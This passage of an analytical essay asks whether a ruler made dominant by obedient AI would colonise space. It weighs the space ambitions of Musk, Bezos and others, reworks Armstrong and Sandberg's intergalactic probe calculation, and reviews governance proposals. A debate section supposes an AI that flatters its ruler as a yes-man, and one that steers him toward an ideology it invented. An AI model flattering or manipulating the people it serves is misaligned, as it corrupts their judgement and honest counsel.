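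A terminal motive is the kind most likely to survive the loss of rivals and customers, so it matters how strongly present behaviour suggests one. If we again assume, for illustration, a 20% chance that an actor has a terminal motive for expansion, a declaration that is 1.5 times as likely from an actor with that motive as from one without it raises the chance to 27%, as before. A costly commitment that is four times as likely raises it from 20% to 50%.

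The starting figure matters as much as the evidence. An observer who began at 5% would reach only 17% after the same commitment. Multiplying the odds by both 1.5 for the announcement and 4 for the spending would raise the original starting figure to 60%, but this would overstate the evidence. A founder who is spending billions on a rocket will announce an inspiring purpose whatever the real one is, so the announcement adds little once the observer knows about the spending.

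The ratios in the table are judgements about the real evidence, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | How many times as likely if the actor has a terminal motive | What a 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's test satellites | 1 | 20% |
| The Emirates' promise of a settlement by 2117 | 1.1 | 22% |
| China's lunar lander | 1.1 | 22% |
| Musk's share award for a Mars colony | 1.2 | 23% |
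| SpaceX's recent spending on Starship | 1.5 | 27% |
| Musk's own money in SpaceX's early years | 4 | 50% |
| Bezos's 26 years as Blue Origin's only funder | 4 | 50% |

China's lander cost far more than the Emirates' promise, but it gets the same low ratio because a government that wanted only prestige would also have built it. Musk's and Bezos's early spending gets the highest ratio because their companies had few or no customers at the time. Even so, a rich man who loved rockets, or wanted to be remembered for them, might have spent the same money without caring whether anyone ever lived in space.

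None of the seven appears to have paid to find out whether mammals can breed in Martian gravity, which is evidence against a terminal motive. Suppose that 30% of actors with a terminal motive, and 3% of the others, would have done so by now. Not having done so then multiplies the odds that an actor has a terminal motive by 0.70 ÷ 0.97, or 0.72, which lowers a 50% chance to 42%.

### What would be left without rivals or customers

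Most of the motives behind today's plans, from China's prestige to Google's sales of computing, depend on other people. These motives would be much weaker if one regime dominated everyone and no longer needed human workers. The Emirates, for example, want engineers for their economy, but AI systems would then run it. Musk's refuge from disaster and Bezos's trillion people would be among the few goals left.

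Some of the audience might remain. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, an online debate between the bloggers Seth Herd and cousin_it, a commenter points out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A dictator with no equals might want to impress subjects with a grand monument, which could be a city on Mars but could also be a tower at home. Herd replies that the most straightforward way for a ruler to be liked is to give people what they want, which for most people is probably not a city on Mars.

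The regime could more easily replace customers as a source of demand, because it might want enormous amounts of computing for itself. That would give it a reason to build solar collectors around the Sun.

Dominance could also give a ruler a new reason not to expand far into space. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, a post on a question-and-answer site, suggests that a ruler would by default not spread through the universe, because somebody could jam the signals to a distant deputy, who would then have to act alone and might ruin everything. This is only one person's hypothesis, but the distances support it. Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest star, so the ruler would not hear of a rebellion there until over four years after it began. A regime obsessed with control might therefore fill the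 Solar System with machines and go no further.

### Reasons that dominance might not remove

Space could help a regime become or stay dominant, which would give even a ruler with no interest in space a reason to go there. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country that captured the sunlight that misses Earth might increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

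Suppose AI gives one country 90% of the world's output. Its lead might not last, because technology has limits, and other countries could catch up once the leader had reached them. But if the leader had by then claimed 90% of the Solar System's resources, its lead would be permanent, because the others could match its technology and still have only a ninth of the resources to use it on.

Davidson is unsure whether a country could take more than its proportional share of space resources. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw the danger and hurried to claim some. It would then keep its advantage without increasing it. But if the first to arrive could shut everyone else out, a modest lead might be enough for total control. Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

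The argument is convincing as long as rivals remain. A regime that had disarmed everyone else on Earth could forbid them to launch, which would take far fewer resources than capturing the Sun's energy. The argument also supports space industry much better than settlement, because collecting solar energy doesn't require people to live in space.

A regime with no human rivals left might still expand into space out of other fears. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives reasons a civilisation might spread to other galaxies. Its dominant group might send police probes to stop dissidents from escaping to places it could never reach. The civilisation might also want to survive exploding stars, or to occupy distant galaxies before aliens could use them against it. Probes sent for these reasons could sit idle forever without building any settlements. But a regime that controlled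 every launch site could stop dissidents from leaving without sending probes, and a fearful ruler might worry that the police probes would rebel.

The people who gain power through AI may also differ from earlier dictators. They might need less skill at political intrigue and more technical foresight, and people with that foresight are more likely to know how much of the universe is within reach. SpaceX already writes about Kardashev's scale, and Altman has talked about Dyson spheres. But knowing how much is within reach doesn't make someone want to claim it. A ruler who took the stakes very seriously might prefer to spend centuries thinking about what the galaxies should be used for.

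### The price of reaching other galaxies

To show how puzzling it is that nobody has seen any aliens, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford, calculated what it would take for humans to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that machines will be able to do any possible task.

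The calculation starts with the payload, a machine that could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and much else. A detailed 1980 design weighed 500 tonnes. But Armstrong and Sandberg thought 30 grams would be enough, including the AI, because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns.

A launcher at home would accelerate the probe, but the probe would need its own rocket to stop. They used the version of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation that holds near the speed of light:

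Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

Here *c* is the speed of light, and the other symbols are as in the original equation. For a nuclear fission rocket, the exhaust speed *u* would be about 4% of the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, the rocket must start out about a million times as heavy as its payload. A 30-gram payload therefore requires a probe of about 31 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg rounded up to 35.

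The number of probes needed depends on how many galaxies they can reach. The universe is expanding, so many galaxies are moving away too fast for a probe to catch. At half the speed of light, a probe could reach about 116 million of them. Sending two to each, in case one hit a grain of dust, would take roughly 231 million probes.

Launching one probe takes (γ − 1)*mc*² of energy. At half the speed of light, γ is 1.155, which gives 4.87 × 10²⁰ joules per probe and 1.13 × 10²⁹ joules for all of them. The power would come from a swarm of collectors around the Sun. If the collectors turned a third of the Sun's output into useful power, and the launchers put half of that into the probes, 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts would be available. At that power, supplying the launch energy would take 1,780 seconds, or about half an hour. The "six hours" of the title is the time for the most demanding design, which uses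 fusion rockets.

| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

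The collectors would be built from material mined on the planet Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels would power the first mining machines, which would launch material into space. Factories there would turn half of it into collectors that beam energy back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to process and position each batch, and assumed that only a tenth of the energy would go into lifting material. Because each batch would speed up the next, the whole planet would be used up in 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

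That looks too fast. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, criticises this part of the plan, and a rough calculation shows how serious the heat would be. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If machines did this in four years, and only 1% as much energy ended up as heat at the surface, the ground would have to reach about 2,100°C to radiate the heat away, which is above iron's melting point of 1,538°C. The machines would have to work much more slowly, but launching the probes doesn't require the whole swarm. A thousandth of it could launch the fission probes in three weeks, compared with half an hour for the whole swarm.

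Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. They calculated that about 31 probes must leave at 99% of the speed of light for one to reach each of the farthest galaxies, and allowed for 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require over 700 trillion probes per galaxy. Rocket efficiency matters less. If the fission rocket got half as much energy from its fuel, each probe would weigh about 9,600 tonnes and the launch would take five or six days.

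The 30-gram payload is even more ambitious. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) objects that living things copy themselves with few resources only because they tolerate errors, failed offspring and very long waits. It says a probe could not do the same if it had to build a particular machine to exact specifications within decades. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) is more optimistic about large probes, and considers them feasible with abilities humanity already has or will soon have. It argues that error-correcting codes could keep the copies accurate, and that limiting the number of generations would give them less chance to evolve.

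A regime would probably have enough energy to launch large probes too. With 500-tonne payloads and fission rockets, it could launch them all in about 94,000 years using 1% of the swarm's power. That is short compared with the journeys, which would last up to several billion years.

### A faint wish and a faint objection

If these figures are even roughly right, the energy required would hardly affect a dominant ruler's decision. Half an hour is about 0.006% of a year, so a ruler who wanted 99.99% of the year's energy for palaces and games could still launch every fission probe with the rest. The ruler would only have to like the idea a little, and could order the launch with a brief instruction to an AI system.

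If the ruler had only a faint wish to expand, an equally faint objection might be enough to prevent it, though a strong wish would overrule such doubts. The ruler might dislike the thought of machines crawling over untouched worlds, or worry that the probes' descendants would come back as enemies. Delay would be tempting because nobody could recall a probe once it was travelling at half the speed of light. Waiting a thousand years would put only a tiny share of the galaxies out of reach, so the ruler could keep postponing the launch.

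Today's spending is a poor guide to what a dominant ruler would do. It identifies people who want to go to space badly enough to pay billions, but a dominant ruler wouldn't need to want it nearly that much. Many people who would never pay for a rocket might use one if it were free. The spending is better evidence that a person doesn't object to going to space, since someone who has paid for rockets for 26 years probably has no deep dislike of using them.

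### One ruler or fifty

The chance of a launch also depends on how many people get to decide. If each of 50 successive rulers independently had a 5% chance of ordering an irreversible launch, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If one ruler held power for the whole period, or AI systems kept to the first ruler's goals, the chance would stay at 5%.

Permanent goals would be new. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that totalitarian regimes have so far always fallen to outside forces or internal resistance, or drifted from their original values.

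Successive rulers would not be independent, however, because each would probably choose and educate the next, and the same AI systems might advise them all. Suppose that in one dynasty out of ten, every ruler has a 50% chance of ordering a launch, and that in the other nine no ruler ever would. A ruler picked at random still has a 5% chance of ordering one. But the chance that a dynasty of fifty rulers ever launches is only about 10%, because all the rulers who might do so are in one dynasty out of ten.

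The 92% figure also assumes that no ruler can permanently ban a launch. If each ruler were as likely to order such a ban, enforced by AI, as to order a launch, the launch would come first only about half the time.

Something similar applies to one ruler who lives for thousands of years and changes along the way. A commenter on Herd and cousin_it's debate describes a ruler with a small chance each day of making a particular wish. The ruler may never make it, even given enough days for it to seem certain, because the ruler might first ask the AI for some other change of personality that reduces the chance to almost zero.

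### Would secure power make its holder better?

Herd thinks such a ruler would change for the better. On this view, people become cruel while competing for power, partly because losing it can mean torture and death for them and their families. A ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI would have no such fear, and could get the truth by asking for it. Herd believes most people feel more empathy than sadism, so a safe ruler would usually grow kinder. Herd still puts the risk of a truly horrible person taking power at 1% to 10%, and would prefer that nobody build such an AI yet.

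The other debater, who writes as cousin_it, replies that the more power rulers have had over people, the worse they have usually treated them. King Leopold II was good to Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese. Rulers have also always wanted yes-men, so they would not accept an AI that argued with them. A flattering AI might let a ruler drift into a private world where other people seemed less and less real.

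One commenter objected that moral progress often comes from hardship, and compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and never has to grow up. Another, commenting on Herd's longer post on the subject, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, called the argument wishful thinking. This commenter said that people who hurt others for a small profit are bad people, whatever their incentives. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could outproduce everyone else.

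We can't settle this from history, since no ruler has ever been completely secure. The point about yes-men is the hardest for Herd to answer, because the ruler would decide how honest the AI should be. Herd's view does have the advantage of requiring only a little goodwill, since such a ruler would give up almost nothing by being generous.

But goodwill towards people doesn't determine what someone wants to do with other galaxies. If Musk and Bezos were kinder, Musk might still want a city on Mars, while Bezos might decide that eight billion happy people were enough. If Herd is right, today's ambitions are a worse guide to the distant future, because the ruler's wishes after centuries of reflection would matter more than their original ones. If cousin_it is right about flattery, an AI that praised every idea might lead the ruler to keep an old ambition long after a frank adviser would have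 talked them out of it.

### When an ambition could still change

Human advisers have the most influence while a ruler needs them. Nixon's advisers talked him out of cancelling two Moon landings, but a ruler whose AI systems did all the work could ignore everyone else, and those systems might then be the only advisers left. One commenter on the debate points out that an AI could nudge its ruler to resolve contradictory beliefs, or could just as well recommend Confucianism, Scientology or an ideology it had invented. The people who train these systems could therefore affect a future ruler's ambitions without intending to, but only before the ruler took control of the training.

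Laws also work best when made in advance. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes delaying large claims on space resources, perhaps through rules that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New treaties could also ban travel beyond the Solar System without international agreement, except for science. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that states may agree most easily on matters that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the Solar System. A regime that nobody could check might ignore any such rule, but this would be harder if developers had already trained AI systems to obey it.

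Forethought also recommends that new laws and institutions expire unless renewed, because nobody yet knows how best to use space. Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Their temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later.

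The best time to negotiate is before anyone knows who will win, because the winner will have little reason to offer the others anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to improve very rapidly. Slower AI development would leave more time to reach such agreements. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries.

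Forethought argues that the United States should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of getting all of it. This holds for anyone who mainly wants safety and comfort, which a small part of the Solar System could provide. But someone who values every galaxy equally has no reason to prefer the split, because the expected share is 80% either way. The people who most want expansion for its own sake may therefore have the least to gain from a simple split.

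They might still accept a different deal. People who cared most about Earth could keep the Solar System, and those who wanted to expand could have the distant galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it valued. But if the deal were permanent and a dictatorship got the galaxies, the dictator's successors or AI systems could rule everyone who ever lived there, and nobody on Earth could reach them in time to help.
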